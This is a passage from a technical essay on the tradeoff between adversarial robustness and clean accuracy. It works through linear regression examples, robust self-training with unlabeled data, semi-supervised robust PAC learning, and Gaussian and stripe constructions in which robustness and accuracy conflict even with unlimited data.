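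Extra points are also safe if, together with the original data, they span the whole space. The data then cover every direction, so w is zero. In the example, adding the point (1, −1, 0), whose output is also 1, forces θ₁ − θ₂ = 1 as well as θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The estimate becomes (1, 0, 1) and the error vanishes. Enough ordinary training points have the same effect, so they remove the loss from the linear model.

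Finally, the appendix states that a single extra point is safe if the part of it that lies in directions the original data leave open (its open part) is an eigenvector of Σ. For example, the point (0, 1, 1) isn't an eigenvector of diag(1, 5, 1), but its open part (0, 1, 0) is. Fitting this point leaves the standard estimator unchanged. If the open part mixes eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, the point raises the error for some θ*. When the missing part of θ* is an eigenvector, as it is here, no single extra point can raise the error as long as the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most twice the smallest.

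Proposition 1 connects the size of the damage to the complexity of the true function, measured by the squared length of its parameter vector:

$$L_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}}) - L_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}) > c \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \|\theta^\star\|^2 - \|\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}\|^2 > \gamma c$$

Here γ is a positive number that depends on the data points and Σ. The error can increase by a large amount only if the true function is much more complex than the one the standard estimator finds. For the points and covariance of the example, γ is 1, so the increase cannot exceed the squared length of the part of θ* that the standard estimator leaves out. With θ* = (1, 0, 1), that squared length is 1 and the error rises by 0.5. With θ* = (3, −1, 2), it is 10 and the error rises by the full 10, from 14 to 24. The proposition agrees with the staircase results, where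 adversarial training hurts when the true function has steps and helps when it is flat.

### Local details and overall shape

Fitting a spline is a form of linear regression, because a spline is a weighted sum of fixed curves and a change of coordinates turns its bending penalty into ordinary length. In those coordinates, the eigenvectors of Σ look like waves along the staircase. Slow waves set the curve's overall shape and have large eigenvalues, so mistakes in them add a lot to the test error, while fast waves carry the local detail and have small eigenvalues. A point slightly to one side of a training example mixes the two, just as (1, 1, 0) mixed a coordinate with a small eigenvalue and one with a large eigenvalue, so fitting that point gets the local detail right but distorts the overall shape.

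Raghunathan and colleagues computed the effect for a ten-tread staircase with training points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding another whole-number point did not change the error. Adding a shifted point at 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 raised it sharply, because the curve then left the training range in a different direction. Points near the edge of that range raised the error most.

In another of their examples, the same effect occurs when training minimizes the sum of the absolute parameters instead of their Euclidean length. Suppose the common input is (1.5, 1, 0), its rare perturbation is (0, 1, 1.5), and a third, unrelated input is (1.5, 0, 1). The true parameters are all 1, so every output is 2.5. Ordinary training on the common input alone gives (5/3, 0, 0), which is correct on the unrelated input but predicts 0 for the perturbation. Adding the perturbation changes the solution to (0, 2.5, 0), which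 predicts 0 for the unrelated input. If that input is more frequent than the perturbation, clean error goes up.

### How far the theory reaches

Theorem 1 assumes squared loss, a linear true function and noiseless outputs. Image classifiers are nonlinear, and people judge them by accuracy. An increase in squared error from 1 to 1.5 need not change any predicted label. The augmented estimator also fits a fixed list of extra points exactly, whereas PGD finds new ones as the network changes. The staircase simulation uses noise and a true worst-case loss, but its input is one-dimensional. Neither the theorem nor the simulation gives an estimate of how many images would be enough.

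The first safe condition also suggests that a shortage of data is not the only cause of the loss. If Σ is the identity, extra points do no harm at any sample size. The loss arises from the combination of a small training set and an unsuitable inductive bias, and changing either one can remove it. A better architecture or regularizer might therefore remove some of the loss that people expect more images to fix.

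The argument also assumes that perturbations never change the correct output. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, relaxed this assumption for two classes that may overlap, so that an attack near the boundary can change which label is more likely. They allowed classifiers of any shape. With infinite data, the decision boundary of the best robust classifier stays within a distance proportional to ε of the most accurate boundary if that boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. Small violations of the assumption should therefore move the boundary only a little. Their guarantee for finite data is far weaker because it requires about $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples in d dimensions, with C between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 0.1, C = 2 and only ten dimensions, that is on the order of 10²⁰ examples.

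Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, looked for the mechanism in real networks. They trained models on separate halves of a dataset and split the clean error into bias, the error of the average prediction, and variance, which reflects how much the predictions depend on the training sample. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet, bias rose steadily with the perturbation budget ε and made up most of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the budget at which the network could no longer fit the attacked training images.

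This is evidence against the popular view that adversarial training makes the decision boundary jagged, since variance would then keep rising. Yu and colleagues found that simple models reproduced the pattern in ten or more dimensions but not in five or fewer, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from a one-dimensional staircase. High bias can still come from a shortage of data. With too few examples, a minimum-norm estimator favors short vectors whichever examples it gets, and this counts as bias even though more examples would remove it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, adding unlabeled data lowered the bias, while widening the networks lowered only the variance.

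### What happens as CIFAR-10 grows

The most direct evidence from photographs comes from Raghunathan and colleagues, who trained a wide residual network, WRN-40-2, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and on subsets as small as 1,250. At each size they compared ordinary training with adversarial training at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. Every network fit its clean training images perfectly. The clean-accuracy gap narrowed as the number of labeled images grew, as it had in the staircase problem.

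They published the gaps for the smaller subsets only as curves, plotted on an axis from zero to eight points. The 2020 paper gives exact accuracies for the full training set at the two smallest budgets. The bottom row of the table shows results for the usual budget, which they tested with a larger network.

| Budget ε | Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Gap (points) | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
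|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | WRN-40-2 | 94.63% | 94.15% | 0.48 | 85.59% |
| 2/255 | WRN-40-2 | 94.63% | 92.69% | 1.94 | 77.87% |
| 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 | 45.8% |

The gap is four times as large at 2/255 as at 1/255, so most of the loss in clean accuracy occurs at budgets larger than the curves cover. The curves stop at half the usual budget because, as Raghunathan and colleagues explained, their network was too small to fit images attacked with larger budgets. Their 2020 experiments also weighted clean and attacked images equally in training, which may have kept the gaps smaller than training on attacked images alone would have.

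None of the curves reaches zero at 50,000 images, so the claim that unlimited data would close the gap is an extrapolation. The 2019 paper acknowledges this, but its conclusion still blames insufficient samples for the tradeoff seen in practice. The 2020 paper says that the tradeoff "could disappear with infinite data." The curves cover a fortyfold range of sample sizes on a logarithmic axis, and over that range a gap shrinking to zero would look much like one that will level off at a point or two. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* contains a similar plot of clean accuracy against training-set size, in which the robust models remain less accurate than the ordinary one when training data are sufficient.

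A trend over one range of sample sizes may not continue into the next, either. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for simple Gaussian and binary data that extra examples can widen the gap between the clean errors of robust and ordinary models, and worked out whether and when the gap starts to shrink. Results on CIFAR-10 hint that the gap there also grows before it shrinks, since with only 100 training images the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Raghunathan and colleagues left such small subsets out of their curves because accuracy was so low.

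Sample size can also determine whether adversarial training helps or hurts robust accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes experiments on CIFAR-10 subsets in which the attacker covers a two-by-two patch of pixels. Adversarial training led to lower error under attack than ordinary training when the subset was large, but higher error when it had few images.

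## The case that unlabeled data is enough

If the clean-accuracy gap comes from having too few images, unlabeled images would be the cheapest remedy. A robust classifier must classify each natural image correctly and give the same answer everywhere within the perturbation budget around it. Only the first requirement depends on a label. Ordinary training already meets it on about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, so what is missing is mostly the second, which a trainer can enforce on any image.

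In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used this idea to develop robust self-training (RST) and proved a theorem about robust error. A year later, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a theorem about clean error, which is more directly relevant to the accuracy gap.

### How robust self-training works

RST has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, without any attack.
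2. Let this classifier assign a pseudo-label to every unlabeled image.
3. Train a second classifier adversarially on both sets together.

The first classifier only has to label unaltered images, and ordinary training gives the best accuracy on those, so pseudo-labels from an adversarially trained model would contain more mistakes. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a WRN-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy.

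With n labeled images and ñ pseudo-labeled ones, the third step minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[a_1\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+a_2\,\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\Big]+\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n}\Big[a_3\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j)+a_4\,\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(f_\theta(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and ℓ_rob is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. The tildes mark the unlabeled images and their pseudo-labels. A trainer can use PGD for the robust terms or replace them with the TRADES penalty.

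Papers differ in how much weight they give pseudo-labeled images. Carmon and colleagues filled half of every training batch with labeled images, so each of their 500,000 pseudo-labeled images counted a tenth as much as a labeled one. Raghunathan and colleagues gave the pseudo-labeled set 90% of the total weight, so each pseudo-labeled image counted about as much as a labeled one. They lowered that share when they trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, because a classifier trained on fewer labels makes more labeling mistakes.

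### Why wrong pseudo-labels still help

The theorem about robust error uses the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning. Let μ be the center of the positive class and −μ the center of the negative one. Carmon and colleagues scaled the noise so that n₀ labeled examples bring the clean error down to one third or less. They proved that these n₀ labels are also enough for an expected robust error of at most 0.1%, given enough unlabeled examples:

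$$\tilde n \;\ge\; 288\, n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

The theorem requires ε²√(d/n₀) to exceed some constant, so it applies when the dimension d is very large compared with n₀. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of unlabeled examples matches the number of examples that any supervised method needs. Robust learning in this model therefore needs more inputs than ordinary learning, but hardly any more labels.

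Both classifiers in the proof are averages of label-corrected examples. The first averages the labeled examples and the second the pseudo-labeled ones, and neither trains against an attack. If g_j is the noise in example j, the second average is

$$\hat w = \gamma\,\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_j\,g_j$$

where γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. An example with a wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ and cancels one with a correct pseudo-label. If two thirds are correct, γ is one third, and the average still points along μ. A linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weight vector, so the shorter length does no harm in itself.

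The noise is harder to handle because the first classifier computed each pseudo-label from the noisy example. The pseudo-label depends on the noise only through its component along the first classifier's weights. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out as ñ grows. The component along the weights doesn't average out, but it adds a vector of length at most about σ, the noise level, which is small compared with the length of μ when d is large.

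Wrong pseudo-labels raise the number of examples needed. They shrink the signal by the factor γ but leave the noise unchanged, so the number needed grows as 1/γ². The proof uses the cautious bound γ ≥ 1/6, which is the main reason its constant is 288, while the constant in the matching guarantee for labeled examples is 4. If 96% of the pseudo-labels were correct, γ would be 0.92 and the increase would be less than 20%.

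*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* compares its work with that of three other groups from 2019. Uesato and colleagues also analyzed self-training in the Gaussian model and tried a version of RST on CIFAR-10 with extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Najafi and colleagues replaced pseudo-labels with soft labels, which spread an image's label over several classes, and weighted them by the adversarial loss. For the Gaussian model, Zhai and colleagues analyzed a method based on principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most.

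Principal component analysis works here because the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin along μ, so unlabeled points vary most in that direction. Labels are needed only to tell which end is positive. The Gaussian model is therefore a favorable case for unlabeled data, because the class boundary can be inferred from the shape of the data. The model also has no clean-accuracy gap to close.

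### The price of irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues modeled the off-topic pictures in web collections by letting only a fraction α of the unlabeled examples carry a signal and making the rest pure noise around the origin. The first classifier still assigns a pseudo-label to every example, but the irrelevant ones contribute nothing along μ on average. The signal therefore shrinks by the factor α, while the noise stays about the same.

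The total number of unlabeled examples must then grow like 1/α², and the number of relevant ones among them like 1/α. If half the images are relevant, self-training needs four times as many images in total and twice as many relevant ones. If a tenth are relevant, it needs a hundred times as many in total. Carmon and colleagues also proved that, for some class centers, self-training fails with fewer examples than this rate requires. If a filter removed the irrelevant images, self-training would need none of the extra ones, which is a good reason to score web images before using them.

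Some relevant images may also be more useful than others. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) describes ways to select or generate images near a model's decision boundary and mix them with some from elsewhere. The best method gave nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the unlabeled data.

### A guarantee for clean error

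Raghunathan and colleagues proved their theorem for noiseless linear regression, the setting where they had shown that correctly labeled extra points can raise clean error. They assumed unlimited unlabeled inputs, which determine the covariance Σ exactly. The true parameter vector θ* fits every labeled example, and its predictions don't change under any allowed perturbation. It therefore makes three of the four RST losses zero: the clean loss on labeled data and the robust losses on labeled and unlabeled data, provided the robust losses measure only how much a prediction changes under attack.

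RST for this problem treats those three losses as strict requirements. Let S be the set of all parameter vectors that meet them. The fourth loss, on unaltered inputs with pseudo-labels, cannot be a strict requirement because the pseudo-labels may be wrong, so RST makes it as small as possible within S. The average squared difference between a prediction and its pseudo-label depends only on Σ and on the distance from the standard estimator:

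$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{rst}}=\arg\min_{\theta\in S}\;(\theta-\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}})^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}})$$

This has the same form as the clean error, with the standard estimator in place of θ*. The clean error of any estimate is its squared distance to θ* in the norm defined by ‖u‖²_Σ = uᵀΣu. RST chooses the point of S nearest to the standard estimator in the same norm.

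Raghunathan and colleagues proved their theorem with coordinates and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but there is a shorter route through Pythagoras. All the requirements are linear equations, so S is flat, like a line or a plane. The step from the standard estimator to its nearest point in S is perpendicular to S in the Σ norm. Since θ* lies in S, the three points form a right triangle:

$$\underbrace{\|\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{clean error, standard}}=\|\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}-\hat\theta_{\mathrm{rst}}\|_\Sigma^2+\underbrace{\|\hat\theta_{\mathrm{rst}}-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{clean error, RST}}$$

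The middle term cannot be negative, so RST never has higher clean error than the standard estimator. The improvement equals the squared distance that RST moved.

Every vector in S predicts the same output at x and at each allowed perturbation of x, and the correct output is also the same, so an attack cannot increase the error. The robust error of RST therefore equals its clean error, which is the lowest it could be.

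The theorem guarantees only that RST is no worse than the estimator that produces its pseudo-labels. This can be any estimator that fits the labeled data, so RST may also be poor if that estimator is poor. The comparison also seems fair to ordinary training, because the standard estimator already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, and ordinary self-training on the unlabeled data would not change it in this problem.

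In d dimensions, at most d linear equations are needed to enforce the requirements, even if the attacker has infinitely many perturbations. Raghunathan and colleagues give a procedure for this that is much like adversarial training. It repeatedly finds a perturbation that changes the current prediction, adds an equation that forbids the change, and solves again. Each new equation covers a direction that the earlier ones missed, so the procedure ends after at most d rounds.

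### The three-dimensional example again

In the earlier example, θ* = (1, 0, 1), Σ = diag(1, 5, 1), and the only training point is (0, 0, 1) with output 1. If the attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input, the training point can become (1, 1, 0), and its output stays 1 because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The RST estimator must then satisfy θ₃ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. It is the vector satisfying these constraints that is closest to the standard estimator (0, 0, 1) in the Σ norm, so it minimizes θ₁² + 5θ₂², which gives θ₁ = 5/6 and θ₂ = 1/6.

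| Estimator | Parameters | Clean error | Change in prediction under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Augmented | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |
| RST | (5/6, 1/6, 1) | 1/6 | 0 |

The clean error of RST is 1/36 + 5/36 = 1/6. Its squared distance from the standard estimator is 25/36 + 5/36 = 5/6. The error and the squared distance sum to 1, which is the standard estimator's error.

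The augmented estimator meets the same requirements as RST. It is also the point of S nearest to the standard estimator, but in Euclidean distance, which weights both coordinates equally even though mistakes in the second matter more. Here the unlabeled inputs only supply Σ, which RST uses to account for this difference by putting most of the change into the first coordinate.

The example also shows why RST needs both a clean loss and a robust loss on unlabeled data. Without the clean loss on pseudo-labels, the training objective would not favor (5/6, 1/6, 1) over other vectors in S, and choosing the shortest vector would give the augmented estimator again. Without the robust losses, the standard estimator would be optimal, even though its predictions change under attack.

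### When the assumptions fail

A finite sample of unlabeled inputs gives only an estimate of Σ. Suppose the sample suggests s in place of 5 for the second entry and gets the rest right. RST then returns (s/(1 + s), 1/(1 + s), 1), and its clean error is

$$\frac{6}{(1+s)^2}$$

This error stays below the standard estimator's error of 1 as long as s is above about 1.45, so a rough estimate is good enough in this example. The same formula applies to unlabeled inputs from a different distribution. If all three coordinates vary equally in that distribution, s is 1 and RST does no better than the augmented estimator, with an error of 1.5. If the second coordinate varies only a fifth as much as the first, the error rises to about 4.2. More data from the wrong distribution would not help, because the estimate would converge to the wrong value.

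The proof also fails when the labels are noisy, because θ* no longer fits the training data exactly and so lies outside S. If the training label is 1 + e instead of 1, the standard estimator has a clean error of 1 + e². RST has a clean error of 1/6 + (11/6)e², because requiring equal outputs spreads the label error to the first two coordinates. RST remains better until e reaches 1, the size of the true output.

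The 2019 staircase simulation by Raghunathan and colleagues has noisy outputs and a limited supply of unlabeled inputs. Ordinary training fits a nearly straight line, which gives good pseudo-labels at whole numbers, including those on steps with no labeled examples. Robust training then flattens the curve around each of these points, so the curve keeps rising in steps where adversarial training alone would have left it level. With 1,000 unlabeled points, the clean error of robust self-training (RST) was similar to that of ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that RST "mostly eliminates" the tradeoff, a weaker claim than the theorem's guarantee.

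The assumption that perturbations preserve the correct output matters most. If θ* = (0, 0, 1) and the rest of the example is unchanged, the standard estimator is exactly right. The attacker's shift now changes the correct output at the training point from 1 to 0, but RST still requires the two predictions to be equal and returns (5/6, 1/6, 1). RST's clean error is 5/6, and unlimited unlabeled data cannot lower it.

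Neural network training also minimizes a weighted sum of the four losses instead of treating three of them as strict requirements, so the triangle argument does not apply. On CIFAR-10, RST recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabeled data could eliminate the tradeoff.

### How many labels robust learning needs in general

Both theorems concern special models. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) studies how far unlabeled examples can replace labeled ones when the data may follow any distribution. Its answer uses u, a robust version of the VC dimension v. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, and u also requires each label to hold across the point's whole attack region. It never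 exceeds v and can be far smaller. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs of length at most 1, with attacks of Euclidean length 0.1, u is about 100 whenever d is large, while v is d + 1, or 3,073 for a CIFAR-sized image.

A simple case shows why u controls the number of labels. Suppose the learner knows which inputs can occur, and some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. The learner can discard every classifier whose answer changes within the attack region of a possible input, without looking at any label. The perfectly robust classifier is among those that remain. Their VC dimension is u, so ordinary learning among them takes a number of labels proportional to u.

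With a finite unlabeled sample, Attias and colleagues use a method that closely resembles RST. A first learner uses the labeled data to find a predictor with low clean error. In doing so, it counts a classifier as wrong wherever an attack could change its answer. The predictor then labels the unlabeled data, and a second learner trains robustly on the result. The predictor's mislabeling accounts for at most a third of the allowed error, the robust learner adds at most another third on the pseudo-labeled data, and returning to the true labels adds at most the last third.

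The method needs about as much data in total as a supervised robust learner, but most of it can be unlabeled. For any n, there is a hypothesis class for which supervised robust learning needs on the order of n labeled examples, while this method needs a constant number of labeled examples and on the order of n unlabeled ones. Ordinary PAC learning has no comparable saving.

Part of the method's advantage over supervised learning has shrunk since 2022. A simpler version, with an ordinary learner in the first step, needs labels in proportion to v. That was an exponential improvement over the supervised guarantees of the time, but Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 theorem proves a similar rate for supervised robust learning. The full method still reduces the label requirement from v to u. The new theorem should also reduce the number of unlabeled examples it needs, because any supervised robust learner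 can be used in the second step.

One consequence is that if a perfectly robust classifier exists, a number of labels roughly proportional to u is enough for low clean error, even when v is infinite and there is no unlabeled data. Knowing which changes preserve the label can therefore make clean accuracy easier to reach, although adversarial training lowers it on CIFAR-10. To reach low clean error with this many labels, the learner may have to output a predictor from outside the original class.

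Robust accuracy still requires the freedom to choose a predictor outside the class being learned. Attias and colleagues proved that, for some classes, a method that must choose a predictor from within the class can fail no matter how many unlabeled examples it has, although it would succeed if it knew the input distribution exactly.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* stays closer to the original class by comparing the learner with the best classifier under a slightly larger perturbation budget. Without using pseudo-labels, its method first goes through every possible labeling of the unlabeled points and keeps one classifier for each labeling that the class can fit robustly. It then uses the labeled data to choose a classifier from this list, and gives each input the chosen classifier's prediction at the nearest point of a fine grid. The list is short enough that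 the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unlabeled points. However, going through all the labelings is infeasible in practice, since even 50 points have about 10¹⁵ of them.

These savings depend heavily on there being a perfectly robust classifier. If the lowest robust error in the class is η, the method of Attias and colleagues guarantees only that robust error is at most about 3η with a number of labels proportional to u. One η comes from the predictor's mistakes in the pseudo-labels, another from the best classifier's own robust error, and the third from the return to the true labels. If the lowest robust error is 10%, the guarantee is about 30%. The tolerant method has the same factor of three.

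When even the best classifier makes mistakes under attack, unlimited unlabeled data cannot always replace labels. Getting close to η itself can take as many labels as the known lower bound for supervised learning, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. With only about u labels, no learner can guarantee an error below 1.5η for some hypothesis classes.

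## The case that data alone cannot close the gap

The Gaussian example of Dan and colleagues showed that the most robust classifier can have lower clean accuracy, and that no amount of data restores the loss. Several other constructions show how large this loss can be and what it depends on.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature matches the label with probability p, and d others carry only a faint trace of it:

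$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

With η around 3/√d, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. Averaging all d of them keeps the signal at η but reduces the noise to 1/√d, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature alone if p = 0.95. To maximize clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features.

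An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can shift each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives the feature the distribution it has in the opposite class. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 2η is about 0.11. A change of that size hardly affects the first feature, whose two possible values are 2 apart.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

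$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 comes from the points where the first feature and the weak ones disagree. On clean data they disagree when the first feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Under attack the weak features always point to the wrong class, so they disagree when the first feature is right, which happens 95% of the time. The classifier cannot distinguish these clean points from the attacked ones. If it follows the weak features, it gains clean accuracy on the 5% and loses robust accuracy on the 95%, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

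More data does not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed a linear support vector machine trained on unlimited data, in a case where the weak features are slightly stronger. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of p, so at p = 0.95 its clean accuracy is more than four points lower than that of ordinary training.

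"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also reports this pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below some correlation threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker pixels back raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. These results are decent support for the idea that adversarial training loses accuracy in linear models by ignoring weakly correlated features. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, since Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training caused no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST once it had converged.

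### Stripes and the size of the budget

Zhang and colleagues gave an example with no noise. The input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between +1 and −1 across stripes whose width equals the attack budget ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but the attacker can push every point into a neighboring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has 50% error with or without the attack, which is the lowest possible robust error.

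The example depends heavily on the attacker's budget. Suppose there are ten stripes, each 0.1 wide, and the attacker can move a point by up to b. The perfect classifier fails under attack within b of each of the nine borders, so its robust error is 18b. Giving an inner stripe the same label as its neighbors adds 0.1 to the error but removes two borders, which subtracts 4b. This lowers the robust error once b exceeds 0.025, a quarter of a stripe's width. The perfect classifier is therefore the most robust one just below that budget, but just above it the most robust classifier mislabels four stripes and gets 40% of clean points wrong.

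*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) covers this sensitivity more generally. If the classes are fully separated relative to the perturbation budget, the most accurate predictor is also the most robust. If the budget is slightly too large for that separation, the most accurate and most robust predictors can differ widely, even when every input has a definite label.

### Exact trade-offs with unlimited data

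For two Gaussian classes with centers μ and −μ and unit noise, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the most robust classifier exactly. If the positive class has probability π and the attacker can move a point by a Euclidean distance ε smaller than ‖μ‖, it is

$$\hat y(x)=\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(x^\top\mu\,\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|\big)-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\Big)$$

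Setting ε to zero gives the most accurate classifier. The attack weakens the evidence from x but doesn't change the second term, which reflects how common each class is. The robust classifier therefore predicts the more common class more often. If the classes are equally common, the second term is zero and the two classifiers are the same.

For ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a positive class with 20% of the data, the formulas give these errors:

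| Classifier | Clean error | Error under attack | Clean error on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 11.2% | 20.8% | 37.9% |
| Most robust | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65.0% |

The 2.5-point gap in clean accuracy remains with unlimited data. A deep network would not remove it either, because Dobriban and colleagues proved that for any classifier, some linear classifier does at least as well on both clean and robust accuracy.

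CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so the two-class result doesn't explain its gap. But with a third class, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are nearly balanced. In one of the paper's examples, three Gaussian classes lie on a line and hold 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The most accurate classifier assigns a region to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts that class has a lower robust error.

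Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied how such a trade-off depends on the number of samples. Their output is a linear function of Gaussian inputs, with parameters θ₀, plus noise. An attacker who moves the input by a Euclidean distance ε can shift the prediction by ε times the length of the estimated parameter vector, so shorter vectors are safer. With unlimited data, the best compromise between clean and robust error is a shrunken copy of the truth:

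$$\theta=\frac{\theta_0}{1+\gamma}$$

The factor γ grows with the weight on robustness. Javanmard and colleagues plotted a setting in which the noise is as large as the signal and the attacker's budget is 0.5. In that setting, minimizing robust error alone shrinks the parameters by about 48%. By their formulas, this shrinkage cuts the squared error under attack by about 14% but raises the clean squared error by about 23%.

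With finite data, the effect of adversarial training on clean error depends on the number of samples per dimension. Below one sample per dimension, training with a small or moderate budget lowers clean error, because shrinking the parameters also suppresses noise. At ten samples per dimension, this benefit has almost vanished, and clean error soon rises with the training budget. As the number of samples per dimension grows without limit, adversarial training reaches the optimal trade-off curve, but even the best available trade-off lowers clean accuracy.

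*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a similar floor in simplified transformers that classify a new point using labeled examples in their input. As both sample sizes go to infinity, ordinary training reaches the lowest possible clean error, but adversarial training with any positive budget stays a constant amount above it, except in the simplest version of the data model.

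### How more data can widen the gap

In all these examples the gap has a floor. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap also need not shrink steadily toward a floor as data is added. They again used two Gaussian classes, with a linear classifier whose weights must lie between −W and W. Their loss, −y⟨w, x⟩, rewards a high score for the correct class, so their gap is a difference in average score rather than in accuracy.

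Both training methods start from u, the average of the label-corrected training examples. Ordinary training gives each feature the weight W or −W, depending on the sign of its average. Under attack, a weight adds to the score only if the feature's average exceeds ε in absolute value. The symbol μ now stands for a feature's true mean in the positive class, and σ stands for its noise.

If ε is larger than μ, more data brings the feature's average closer to μ, and so below ε. Ordinary training then becomes more likely to use the feature, while adversarial training becomes more likely to ignore it. When ε is larger than μ for every feature, the gap widens with each new example and approaches a positive limit. Chen and colleagues call this the strong adversary regime.

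In the weak adversary regime, where ε is smaller than μ, the gap eventually shrinks to zero, but it widens first. With very few examples both methods are close to guessing. Ordinary training improves sooner because it needs only the right sign, while adversarial training needs the average to clear ε. If all features have the same mean and noise, the gap keeps widening at least as long as

$$n<\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\;2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2$$

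The gap shrinks for good once n exceeds a similar expression with an unspecified constant added to the logarithm. When the noise is twice the signal, the rise lasts for at least 6 examples if ε is half of μ, and at least 24 if ε is 95% of μ. When the noise is a hundred times the signal, those minimums become 15,000 and about 60,000 examples. A dataset as large as CIFAR-10 could therefore lie entirely in the rising stage, although these formulas can't predict where real photographs fall.

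A lemma in the proof incorrectly gives the robust classifier a weight of −W when a feature's average lies between 0 and ε. The weight should be zero, which has the highest available score under attack, while −W has the lowest. This correction halves the gap at every sample size but does not change the regimes or thresholds.

The strong regime can also arise because the model is too limited. Chen and colleagues studied features that take only the values θ and −θ and match the label's sign with probability (1 + τ)/2. Here the strong regime begins at ε = τθ, the feature's mean. In one of their plotted cases, θ = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the linear classifier's gap never closes. But rounding the inputs to ±1 first, as Schmidt and colleagues did for black-and-white pixels, would make the attack harmless. This fits Nakkiran's proposal, which Morris and colleagues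 discuss, that adversarial training loses accuracy because the model class is not complex enough.

### When more data hurts the robust model itself

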